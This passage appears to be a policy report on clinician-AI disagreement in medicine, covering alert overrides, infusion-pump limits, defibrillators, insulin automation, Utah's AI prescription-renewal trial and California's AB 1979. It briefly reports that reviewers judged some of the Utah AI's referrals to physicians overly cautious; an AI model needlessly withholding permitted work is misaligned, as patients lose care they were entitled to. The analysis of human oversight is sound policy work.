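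The same study shows how overriding can become routine. The software raised 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Across both hospitals, clinicians overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts, with no reason recorded for 37.7%. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers found only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant, although they had deliberately chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. A doctor who dismissed all of those alerts unread would have been right 93% of the time but would have missed all 28 relevant ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns of this habit of dismissing alerts.

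Narrower alerts may work better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied an alert for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, which may often have been sensible. Even for this narrow alert, override rates differed widely between departments, at 4% in emergency departments and 52% in family and internal medicine.

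It is hard to tell from an override rate alone whether the clinicians or the AI were right. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper from a company that works on clinical AI, lists five causes of an override. The clinician may know something that is missing from the record, reach a different conclusion from the same facts, lack time, have to follow a protocol, or lack the skill to carry out the recommendation. For example, a nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on a certain heart drug might refer the patient to a cardiologist even though the advice to start it was right. A hospital that treated all such overrides as evidence against the advice would switch off good recommendations. A high acceptance rate can also mislead, because a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations may not be judging them at all.

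On balance, medication alerts seem to help. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a US federal review, found moderate evidence that the software reduces medication errors and weaker evidence that it prevents harm from drugs. Studies usually measured benefits or harms but not both, so the reviewers could not estimate the net effect. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, which covers 69 studies, also reports mostly beneficial results. The exceptions include the Pennsylvania trial and a hospital where surgical infections rose after it introduced an alert to shorten antibiotic courses around heart operations.

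### When the pump should win

Infusion pumps are the best case for letting a machine overrule a clinician. Many store a list of drugs with a maximum dose for each, and a hospital can set some of those maximums as hard limits. If a doctor orders 5 mg of a painkiller an hour, a nurse types 50 by mistake, and the hospital's hard limit is 20, the pump will not start.

The nurse mistyped the dose rather than deciding that 50 mg was right, and the pump enforced what she and the doctor both intended. Nobody else is likely to check the dose before it enters the vein, and an overdose could stop the patient's breathing within minutes. A warning that the nurse could dismiss with one key would protect the patient less, because someone who has just dismissed twenty pointless alerts may dismiss this one too.

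The limit is also easy to inspect. Pharmacists and doctors can agree in advance that no patient on an ordinary ward should get more than 20 mg an hour, and a nurse can read the number and explain it. She has no comparable rule to read and explain when software predicts sepsis.

But some patients need more than a fixed limit allows. A woman dying of cancer who has taken opioids for years may need 30 mg an hour, and a limit of 20 would leave her in pain. The hospital can set a higher limit for its palliative ward, or let a second nurse and a pharmacist release the dose together. It should also count how often the limit blocks a dose that the doctor meant to give. The limit is probably in the right place if, out of a hundred blocked doses, 98 were typing errors and two were deliberate. If 40 were deliberate, the hospital is using a limit meant to catch typing errors to settle disputes about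 treatment.

### Three answers to disagreement

Philosophers have proposed rules for what to do when a clinician and an AI system disagree. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, group these rules into three types: deferring to the AI, letting the clinician overrule it, and asking for a second opinion.

Supporters of deferring to AI appeal to its accuracy. Bjerring and Busch hold that a doctor who takes evidence seriously will follow a superior AI system, though they worry that this would violate patient-centered medicine. Grote and Berens suggest that deferring can be reasonable even when doctor and machine are equally confident, because the algorithm has probably learned from several experts. Pozzi and colleagues object that deference can turn into over-reliance, and a doctor who cannot reconstruct the reasons for a treatment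 cannot answer to the patient for it.

Letting clinicians overrule the machine gives the person responsible for a decision the power to make it, and the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing an AI system be able to overrule it. The weakness is that clinicians can overrule it wrongly, as they did for 55 of every 100 kidney alerts in the outpatient clinics.

Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a "rule of disagreement", under which another doctor decides if the AI's diagnosis differs from that of the doctor in charge. This takes up a colleague's time only in disputed cases. But no second doctor checks the cases where the AI and the first doctor agree, including those where the first doctor has simply accepted the AI's error.

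Asking a second doctor to settle disagreements between the first doctor and the machine is better than following the machine only if she is right more often than it is in those cases. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the machine was right for 90, including 15 of the 20 about whom it and the first doctor disagreed. If the second doctor picked the right answer for 16 of those 20, the total would rise to 91. If she managed only 12, because disputed cases are harder than average, it would fall to 87.

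Pozzi and colleagues think none of the three rules fits every case. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding from the gut. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is afraid of bleeding. Medical guidelines allow both options. The doctor and the software may each be partly right, and a second doctor could add another defensible view without resolving the disagreement. The disagreement is still useful because it can prompt the doctor to discuss the risks of clotting and bleeding with the patient.

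Pozzi and colleagues do not match the three answers to grades of force. The evidence above suggests the following match.

| Grade of force | Best answer to disagreement | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Passive advice or interruptive alert | The clinician overrules | Few enough alerts that she reads them |
| Alert that demands a reason | The clinician overrules, and a colleague later reviews a sample of reasons | Someone with time to review them and power to change the alert |
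| Hard stop or binding protocol on a matter of judgment | A second opinion | A colleague who can answer before the delay does harm |
| Hard stop at a fixed safety limit | The machine prevails | A limit that correct doses almost never exceed, and a way to release the exceptions |

A second opinion is practical only for blocks that fire rarely. The near-hard stop in Pennsylvania fired about once a day, which a pharmacy can handle. A five-minute call about each of the 4.4 million alerts in the Saudi hospitals would have taken about 370,000 hours.

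The colleague also has to be within reach. MeriTalk reported that Senator Markey has described nurses who need permission from a supervisor "three floors away". The arrangement can work when the colleague is near. The AI Incident Database (2026) includes a report from a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, where a sepsis alert called for fluids and a nurse objected that they could dangerously overload the patient. A physician then ordered a different treatment.

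A rule should also specify what happens to the patient while staff wait for a decision. In the Pennsylvania trial the order stayed blocked, so the patient bore the risk of any delay. For a sepsis protocol, the hospital could let the nurse hold back a risky step such as fluids while she calls the doctor, but have her go ahead with a low-risk step such as a blood test. For a dying patient in pain, it could let the doctor's morphine order go through if no pharmacist has answered within ten minutes, provided the dose is below the pump's hard limit. The pharmacist would review the order afterwards.

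## When a machine may act without a clinician

The ways of settling a disagreement at the bedside work only if a colleague can answer before the delay does harm, and sometimes nobody can. When a heart goes into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that pumps no blood, the patient loses consciousness within seconds and usually dies within minutes without an electric shock. In other cases there is time, but the patient can't get to a clinician. Some machines have also done well enough on a narrow task, and have a safe enough fallback when they fail, that a doctor's approval would add little.

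Each of these reasons justifies letting a machine act alone only as far as that reason requires. For instance, a lack of time does not justify leaving people out of a decision they could have made the week before.

### The implanted defibrillator

An implanted defibrillator sits under the skin of the chest, with a wire that usually runs into the heart. It measures the time between heartbeats. If the heart beats faster than a rate the doctor has set, for longer than a set time, the device starts treatment. For some fast rhythms it first tries a burst of rapid pacing. If that fails, or if the rhythm is fibrillation, it charges for a few seconds and delivers a shock. Then it checks the rhythm again and can repeat the shock several times.

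The device takes each of these steps without approval from a doctor or anyone else. The doctor chooses its settings beforehand and reads its records afterwards.

Moss, Zareba and colleagues tested the device in *Prophylactic Implantation of a Defibrillator in Patients with Myocardial Infarction and Reduced Ejection Fraction* (2002), a trial of 1,232 people whose hearts pumped weakly after a heart attack. Over an average of 20 months, 14.2% of those with a defibrillator died, compared with 19.8% of those without one, which is about one death avoided for every 18 devices.

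Doctors can make a device safer by restricting when it acts, even though they are absent when it does. In a later trial of 1,500 patients, *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming* (2012), Moss and colleagues found that devices set to act only at heart rates of at least 200 beats a minute gave far fewer unnecessary treatments than devices with conventional settings, and about half as many patients died.

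### Switching it off for a dying patient

A person dying of cancer or heart failure may develop the heart rhythms that an implanted defibrillator treats. The device will keep delivering shocks, which can feel like a kick in the chest, unless someone has switched that function off.

In *Management of Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators in End-of-Life Care* (2004), Goldstein, Lampert and colleagues asked relatives of 100 people who had died with an implanted defibrillator about the deaths. Clinicians had discussed switching the device off in only 27 cases, mostly in the last few days of life. Eight patients had received a shock in the minutes before they died.

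Defibrillator records don't depend on relatives' memories, which may be wrong. Kinch Westerdahl and colleagues, in *Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Therapy Before Death* (2014), analysed 125 defibrillators obtained after patients' deaths in Sweden. In the last 24 hours of life, 31% of the patients had received shocks. Just over half (52%) had a do-not-resuscitate order, yet 65% of that group still had shocks switched on a day before death. About 34 in every 100 patients therefore had both a do-not-resuscitate order and a device that could still shock them.

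These studies are more than ten years old, and some of the patients were probably unconscious when they were shocked. The figures are better evidence of how often staff forgot the device than of how much patients suffered.

Professional guidance clearly allows clinicians to switch off an implanted heart device. Under the Heart Rhythm Society's 2010 consensus statement, a patient with decision-making capacity may refuse the device or ask for its withdrawal, whether or not she is dying, and a surrogate may do so for a patient who lacks capacity. The statement does not classify this as assisted suicide or euthanasia. A clinician who objects need not do it personally but should find a colleague who will. The statement also advises doctors to discuss the subject before implanting the device and again as the patient's health changes.

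Switching off a defibrillator's shocks does not itself stop the heart. Many defibrillators also work as pacemakers, and a clinician can leave the pacing on. Some patients would die quickly without it.

A clinician switches off an implanted defibrillator's shocks with a programmer, a special computer that a hospice or family doctor may not have. In most models, a strong magnet taped over the device also suspends the shocks for as long as it stays there. But when a patient is at home at night, there may be nobody there who has a magnet or knows what it does.

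Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, describe the same weakness in software that manages a patient over weeks. They argue that the formal power to override the software does not give people effective control if they can no longer correct the course of care in time. They also propose that permission to act can lapse, because a patient's condition and goals change after she agrees. Their proposal still needs testing, but it fits the defibrillator well. A man who accepts the device at 60 because he wants to survive a cardiac arrest has not, by doing so, agreed to shocks while he is dying of cancer at 74.

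A hospital could require clinicians to record whether a patient has an implanted defibrillator, and what she wants done with it, before they complete a do-not-resuscitate order or a hospice referral. The hospice would keep a magnet to suspend the shocks, and so would the family of a patient dying at home. The device should not switch itself off when a model predicts death, because some patients with months to live still want the shocks and an automatic shutdown would override their wishes.

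### Insulin every five minutes

Automated insulin delivery connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump. The sensor takes a reading about every five minutes, far more often than any clinic could respond to. In one widely used system, Control-IQ, software forecasts the patient's glucose 30 minutes ahead. It reduces the insulin if the forecast is below 112.5 milligrams per decilitre, stops it below 70 and increases it above 160. Above 180, it can also give an extra dose, at most once an hour.

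The patient has to enter what she is about to eat. The software calculates doses from the basic rates and ratios her clinician prescribes. If the sensor signal disappears, the pump returns to the prescribed rates. The patient can turn off the automatic mode or disconnect the pump whenever she likes.

Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues tested this system in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019). The 112 patients who used it increased their time in the target range from 61% of the day to 71%. The 56 patients in the comparison group, who had a sensor and a pump without the automatic control, stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. No patient in either group had severe low blood sugar. One patient using the system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids, after the part that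 carries insulin into the body failed.

The pump cannot take back insulin it has delivered, but it can deliver less over the next hour, and the patient can eat sugar. Liu and Liu distinguish being able to undo an action from still being able to bring the patient's care back to an acceptable course. The pump passes the second test as long as someone notices the alarm. A patient who is too ill or confused to respond has lost much of the protection that made it safe to let the pump act.

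### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina long before the patient notices anything, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens for this damage in a family doctor's office without an eye specialist. An assistant photographs both retinas. If the software detects more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. If not, it recommends another screening in 12 months. It gives no result if the pictures are too poor.

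The original authorisation covered adults with no existing diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. People with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision or floaters need a specialist instead. The software does not choose a treatment, and the family doctor can refer a patient whatever the result.

In *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues enrolled 900 patients and compared the software's results with those of an expert reading centre. The software, made by a company Abràmoff founded, detected 87.2% of patients with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it.

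Among 1,000 patients of whom 200 have the disease, those rates would mean about 26 missed cases and 74 needless referrals. A missed case is more serious than an unnecessary trip to a specialist, although the disease usually progresses slowly enough that next year's screening offers another chance to detect it.

Without AI screening, many patients get no eye examination. Wolf, Channa and colleagues studied 164 people aged 8 to 21 in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024). Everyone assigned to AI screening at the diabetes clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those given education and a referral to an eye doctor. Of the patients with a positive AI result, 64% then went to an eye doctor.

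Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of the benefit, though one tested adults and the other tested young people. The software would detect about 174 of the 200 patients with the disease, and about 110 of those detected would see a specialist. With ordinary referrals, 44 of the 200 would see one. A less accurate test can do more good if everyone takes it and most people would miss the more accurate one.

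### Utah's prescription renewals

The fourth case depends most on the shortage of clinicians. A 2024 law lets Utah suspend some of its own rules while a company tests AI under state supervision. Doctronic now has permission to test an AI system that renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which has signatures from October 2025 despite being titled a draft, set an initial term of 12 months and allowed the company to request one extension of up to 12 more.

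A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or prescription label. The system checks Surescripts, a prescription database, for a more recent prescription. It then asks about her condition, side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests, and applies clinical guidelines to her answers. If a renewal is appropriate, the system can authorise 30, 60 or 90 days' supply.

The system may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. It must refer a case to a physician when the information conflicts or the patient's condition is too complex. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one. The amount of routine checking falls in three phases:

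| Phase | Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

News reports describe these terms differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says 10% of cases are reviewed in phase two. At that rate, most of the first unsupervised renewals would go unreviewed.

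Even the third phase would not detect rare errors quickly. If the system handled 10,000 renewals a month and made ten serious errors, a 5% sample would catch one every two months on average, after the prescription had gone out. The approved list includes drugs for which an error could cause serious harm, such as the blood thinner apixaban. A needless interruption could also cause serious harm, because a patient who runs out of the drug may have a stroke.

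The state or the company can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Under the agreement, the doctor who first prescribed the drug has no such power and no part in the renewal. Suppose she let a prescription run out because she wanted to examine the patient before continuing it. The database would show an ordinary prescription with no refills left, and the AI might renew it. That would be a machine override, although the patient would not know that the doctor disagreed and the software would have no record of it.

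Access to her notes might reveal the disagreement. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state's AI office considered whether the trial should require access to the patient's existing health record. It weighed the advantages against how much information clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions.

Critics also think a renewal gives a clinician a chance to notice new problems. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician works out whether the drug is the cause. Doctronic's system asks about side effects, but a patient who does not connect a rash with her tablets may not report it.

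The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement late, and called for the state to suspend the trial immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and noted that the board's role is advisory. The two sides have since set up a joint working group, according to Fierce Healthcare.

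Utah can suspend only its own rules. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

### Utah's early results

Fierce Healthcare reported that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician. The reviewing physicians thought 69% of these referrals were appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

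Per 1,000 requests, that would be 720 recommended renewals. The first physician would accept about 655 of them and question 65. A second physician reviewed the questioned cases. At least one physician agreed with 97% of the recommendations, which leaves about 22 recommendations that neither accepted.

The 97% overstates the system's performance somewhat. A second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but no second physician checked the 655 that the first had accepted for mistakes. The reviewers also worked with Doctronic and judged the information its AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a question it had failed to ask. The state has begun an independent review.

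The trial was still in phase one in August, and a doctor had to approve every renewal, so these results do not yet show what happens without that approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the trial, records no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, and the office had no robust evidence of benefit. Even if none of the 250 patients in phase one came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1 in 80.

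Utah is extending the idea. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three new trials that the state announced in October. August AI would renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness would draft exercise plans for pelvic floor problems, and Nolla Health would prescribe treatment for mild to moderate acne. Nolla's trial goes further than Doctronic's because its AI could start a treatment that no doctor has chosen for the patient. The French article *L'Utah va devenir le premier État à autoriser l'IA à examiner des patients* explains that two doctors will at first review each prescription before it goes out. All three companies need the state's written approval before moving to a later phase.

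### An AI that may ask but not advise

Google's g-AMIE leaves more of the decision to a doctor. It is designed to interview patients by text without giving individualized medical advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines such advice as a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or tests, or a recommendation tailored to that patient, including further tests and lifestyle changes.

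One part of the system questions the patient. It takes a general history, lists possible diagnoses and asks questions that could distinguish between them, then summarises the conversation and lets the patient correct the summary. A second part checks every message and removes any advice before the patient sees it. A third writes a note for the doctor with the history, findings, likely diagnoses and proposed plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

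The doctor can read the whole conversation and edit the note and the message. She then either authorises the message or arranges to talk to the patient herself. The design saves her time because she doesn't have to be present during the interview.

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE in 60 simulated consultations with actors playing the patients. They compared it with two groups: family doctors in their first five years of independent practice, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both groups were under the same ban on advice as g-AMIE, and experienced doctors reviewed everyone's work. Independent physicians rated g-AMIE's interviews, summaries, diagnoses and plans above those of both groups, and the decisions after review were also better. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took doctors less time than full consultations had taken in earlier research.

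The comparison put the clinicians at a disadvantage, because doctors don't normally interview patients without giving any advice. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who may have been more used to such work, did better than the doctors on many measures. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

The study also tested the doctor's review under good conditions. In one example, g-AMIE's note did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. A doctor with two minutes and thirty notes to read might miss such an omission. The patient would also still be waiting for advice, so such a service needs a time limit for the review and a way to send emergencies straight to a person.

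### Where there is no doctor

Requiring a doctor to authorise everything can leave patients without care if there are too few doctors. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). According to Doctronic's proposal to the state, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas.

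The argument is weaker than it first appears for Doctronic's own service, because the company has more than 100 physicians in Utah who offer video visits for $39. An AI renewal costs $4, so patients can reach a doctor if they have another $35 and time for a call. The extra cost is a real obstacle for someone who takes four drugs, but the state could also remove it by paying for the visits.

In parts of sub-Saharan Africa the shortage is much worse. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes software in Tanzania that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis and can run without the internet or a trained reader. In an early study, the software scored a patient with tuberculosis higher than one without it about 84% of the time. Its main advantage is that it works where there is no radiologist, so requiring a radiologist to read every image would defeat its purpose.

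Brown and Yamoah nevertheless include human override in their minimum standard for using such systems, along with explanations that patients can understand and consent that makes clear an AI is involved. They write that patients in the Tanzanian programmes don't learn that software has read their X-rays and have no formal way to ask a clinician to check the result. If the software wrongly clears someone with tuberculosis, that person goes home untreated and may infect others. The law offers little protection, since by 2024 only seven African countries had drafted national AI strategies and none had formal AI regulation.

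The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because patients can have a way to reach a person without a person reviewing every case. Suppose a mobile clinic X-rays 200 people a day and a clinician in the nearest town can read 20 images a day. If she had to read every image, 180 people would go without a result. If the software's results took effect immediately and she read only the disputed and uncertain images, she could keep up as long as those were no more than a tenth of the total.

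However, patients cannot be the only ones to raise a dispute. A patient who has been told that her lungs are clear has no reason to ask for a second reading, and she may not know that software did the first. The clinic could send the clinician every negative image from a patient who has coughed for more than two weeks or lost weight.

Some places may not have even that clinician. Liu and Liu regard this as a question of fairness, because the ability to correct an AI's mistake depends partly on access to monitoring and rescue. A strict minimum standard would keep the software out of such places and leave some people with tuberculosis undiagnosed. But a programme that can pay for an X-ray machine can probably also pay for someone to answer a telephone, so its managers should have to show that they tried to find someone before claiming the exception.

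## Wording the rule

Anyone who drafts a rule against machine overrides has to choose which systems and decisions it covers, who must follow it, how strict it is, what protects a clinician who refuses, and who enforces it. California made most of these choices in Assembly Bill 1979 (AB 1979), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The law has two main rules, given in full in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), a bill tracker's copy of the text. Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when a clinical decision support system informs her care of a patient. They also may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a professional license, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing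 one.

### Which systems and which decisions

On 2 July the bill still covered "automated decision systems", which include statistical models and data analytics, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The duty to protect clinicians' judgment now applies only to an "artificial intelligence system". California defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate output.

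The narrower definition spares hospitals from applying the law to every old alert that follows a fixed rule, but those alerts can override clinicians too. The near-hard stop in the Pennsylvania trial followed such a rule and would probably fall outside AB 1979. A nurse usually can't tell whether an alert came from inference or a fixed rule, so she may not know whether the law protects her. California's law on insurers, SB 1120, avoids this problem by covering any algorithm or software tool.

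Hospitals have a reasonable complaint about rules that treat all software alike. A coalition of health organizations objected to another bill in the California Hospital Association's letter *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), saying that disclosure forms designed for modern AI would generate useless paperwork for older systems. But a drafter can exempt older software from the paperwork and still let clinicians override that software.

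AB 1979 covers systems that aid decisions on the "timing of care" as well as on diagnosis and treatment, so it can apply to software that puts a patient at the back of a queue. It excludes appointment booking, but only to the extent that the booking does not require a professional license. Software that decides which patients with suspected cancer can wait two months might still be covered.

The ban on AI performing licensed functions reserves some decisions for licensed people but doesn't list them, so a hospital has to consult the licensing laws to find out what AI may not do. The Medical Board of California points out that even before AB 1979, only a licensed person could practice medicine in the state. The ban's main effect may therefore be to place a clear duty on the organization that deploys the software.

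The ban could also cover software that helps patients. Software that screens for diabetic eye disease tells a patient whether she needs a specialist, and a regulator might call that a diagnosis. The clinic could reply that a family doctor ordered the test and acts on the result. AB 1979 has no exception for FDA-authorized devices, so a drafter who wants to keep such screening should add one.

### Who owes the duty, and to whom

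AB 1979 puts the duty on the organizations that write protocols and choose thresholds, which is fitting because the problem often starts with an employer's order. It does not cover insurers or developers.

Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes a companion law, SB 503, which applies from the same date. It requires developers and health care providers to make reasonable efforts to identify systems that could worsen care for people of a particular race, sex or age, and to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. Developers must also document their training data and how they tested for bias. Hospitals could use that information to compare error rates between groups, which manufacturers often make impossible today. Because SB 503 is about bias, it does not stop a score that is equally accurate for all groups from being used to override a doctor.

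AB 1979 protects the judgment of nurses as well as doctors, since California licenses both under the same division of its code. But the nurses must be "acting within their scope of practice". A hospital could argue that canceling a sepsis protocol is a doctor's decision, and the nurse would again have to phone for permission.

The law also refers to "a" licensed provider, so a hospital might argue, as it could under the EU's AI Act, that a committee of doctors may overrule the doctor treating the patient. The words "in their care of a patient" suggest the legislature meant the treating clinician, but a drafter can remove the doubt by specifying the clinician responsible for the patient.

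### Three versions of the duty

The central duty in AB 1979 went through three versions in 2026. An early version banned AI that replaces a clinician's judgment. A later one barred decisions based solely on AI output. By 2 July the bill had the "reasonable steps" wording that became law.

A ban on replacing clinicians' judgment is aimed at the outcome, so it would prohibit a policy that turns a 4% survival score into an order to stop ventilation, even if a doctor signs the order. But "replace" is hard to apply. If a doctor thinks her patient is improving, then sees the score and changes her mind, the software may have replaced her judgment or only informed it. A cautious hospital might give up useful software because it could not tell in advance which uses were legal.

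A ban on decisions based solely on AI output is easier to follow, because the hospital only has to make sure a person also considers something else. That also makes it easy to evade, as the insurers' medical directors showed. It does little for a nurse who disagrees with an alert but has to obey a protocol, since the hospital can say that the doctors who wrote the protocol made the decision.

The enacted wording addresses that nurse's problem better because it concerns whether she can use her judgment, not where the decision came from. It can require an employer to change its protocols, staffing or training. In exchange, the legislature required only reasonable steps, so a hospital that takes them has complied even if, on some nights, a nurse cannot in practice refuse. The law also protects only the ability to use judgment, so it is not a sign of a violation if a doctor could disagree with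 the software but never bothers to.

| Duty | A nurse needs a doctor's permission to depart from a sepsis protocol | A doctor signs every recommendation without checking it |
|---|---|---|
| AI may not replace judgment | Probably a violation | A violation, but hard to prove |
| No decision based solely on AI output | Probably allowed | A violation, unless she considered anything else |
| Reasonable steps to preserve the ability to judge | Arguably a violation | Probably allowed, if she had the time and power to refuse |

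The law firm Holland & Knight overstates the final duty when it summarizes it as requiring steps to ensure that a provider "exercises independent clinical judgment". The duty is to preserve the provider's ability to do so, as another law firm, Sheppard, explains in *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026).

The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill. Assemblymember Mia Bonta, who wrote it, cited a 2023 study in which advice from a systematically biased model reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%. She argued from this that having a human in the loop does not solve every problem. The study supports a stronger duty than the one she got, because those clinicians were presumably free to reject the bad advice and often failed to.

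The California Hospital Association and Kaiser Permanente were listed as opposing AB 1979 unless the legislature amended it, though the Medical Board of California warned that the list might be out of date after the July changes. In their letter against AB 2575, the hospitals took the general view that clinicians already "retain full oversight and responsibility" and AI only assists them. If that is true, the enacted duty should require hospitals to change very little. A hospital where nurses need permission to depart from an alert would have to change more.

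### Four hundred approvals in a day

Suppose a hospital has a doctor approve 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour shift. She has 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. Her screen has a button for rejecting a recommendation, and the hospital has never punished anyone for using it.

The ability to judge is better read as including the time to do it. The hospital could still argue that she has kept that ability, since nothing prevents her from pressing the button. AB 1979 sets no minimum time, so a court would have to decide whether the workload was reasonable.

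The average alone would not be enough to decide that. If 380 of the recommendations are routine renewals that take 10 seconds each, the doctor has almost 21 minutes for each of the other 20. If all 400 are about whether to send someone home from an emergency department, 72 seconds is too little to read the record and think about it.

A legal minimum of, say, five minutes per recommendation would waste time on the renewals and might still be too short for the emergency patients. A doctor could also leave each record open for five minutes without reading it. A better rule would make the hospital set a workload for each type of decision, based on how long a careful review takes, and keep records of review times and disagreements for an inspector.

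### Who can enforce it

AB 1979 gives the state's two medical boards jurisdiction over violations by physicians. A licensing board can also seek a court order if a violation amounts to practicing without a license, as when a clinic lets AI diagnose patients by itself.

It doesn't fit the case of the doctor with 400 approvals well. The hospital set her workload, but it isn't a physician, and giving a doctor too little time isn't unlicensed practice. AB 1979 leaves other agencies' powers intact, so a hospital regulator might still act, but the law doesn't assign it the job. A doctor who owns a small practice could therefore face a clearer threat of enforcement than a large hospital that does the same thing.

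The June version of a related bill, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), shows how a drafter could fill this gap. It set out separate enforcement provisions for hospitals, clinics and physicians, but these covered only a duty to give staff information about the software.

### Retaliation and the veto of AB 2575

AB 1979 does not prohibit an employer from punishing a clinician who disagrees with AI. AB 2575, by Assemblymember Liz Ortega, was meant to prohibit this, but Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed AB 1979.

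The April version of AB 2575 would have required hospitals to tell staff that workers providing direct care could override a system's output when they judged it appropriate for the patient, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026). The June version dropped that notice but kept a ban on retaliation. An employer could not punish a worker's professional judgment "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," the software's output. Workers could complain to the Labor Commissioner, who enforces California's employment laws. The ban protected nurses who followed an alert as well as those who overrode it, because protecting only overrides would give anxious staff a reason to override.

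The bill also had a liability clause. Suppose software recommends ten times the right dose, a nurse does not notice, and the patient sues. The developer argues that the nurse's failure to override was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the link between the developer's mistake and the harm. AB 2575 would have barred developers and hospitals from using that argument to escape liability, though they could still have presented evidence that the nurse shared the blame. National Nurses United (2026) said the clause would stop companies from scapegoating health workers. Both clauses remained in the final version, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026).

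The California Hospital Association and its allies objected that the bill would let workers override software "without review or supervision" and expose a hospital to liability whenever it corrected a clinician's mistake through peer review or discipline. The June text was narrower than that, since it kept a worker's duty to meet the standard of care and banned only punishment based solely on the override.

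But the hospitals had found a real difficulty. If a nurse dismisses a correct sepsis alert and her patient dies, the override is the mistake, so a hospital cannot easily discipline her for poor care without also disciplining her for disagreeing with the software. The word "solely" also weakens the protection for nurses, because a hospital that wants to punish a justified override can cite a second reason, such as the nurse being late twice last month.

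According to Holland & Knight, Newsom vetoed the bill because he considered the "solely based on" standard impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. He praised the bill's goals and urged the legislature to return to them.

Both objections concern details a drafter could change. A ban on punishing someone "because" of an override, with a clear rule on who must prove what, would work better than a ban on punishing them "solely" because of one. The Labor Commissioner could decide why the employer acted, and clinicians in the nurse's own profession could decide whether her care was acceptable.

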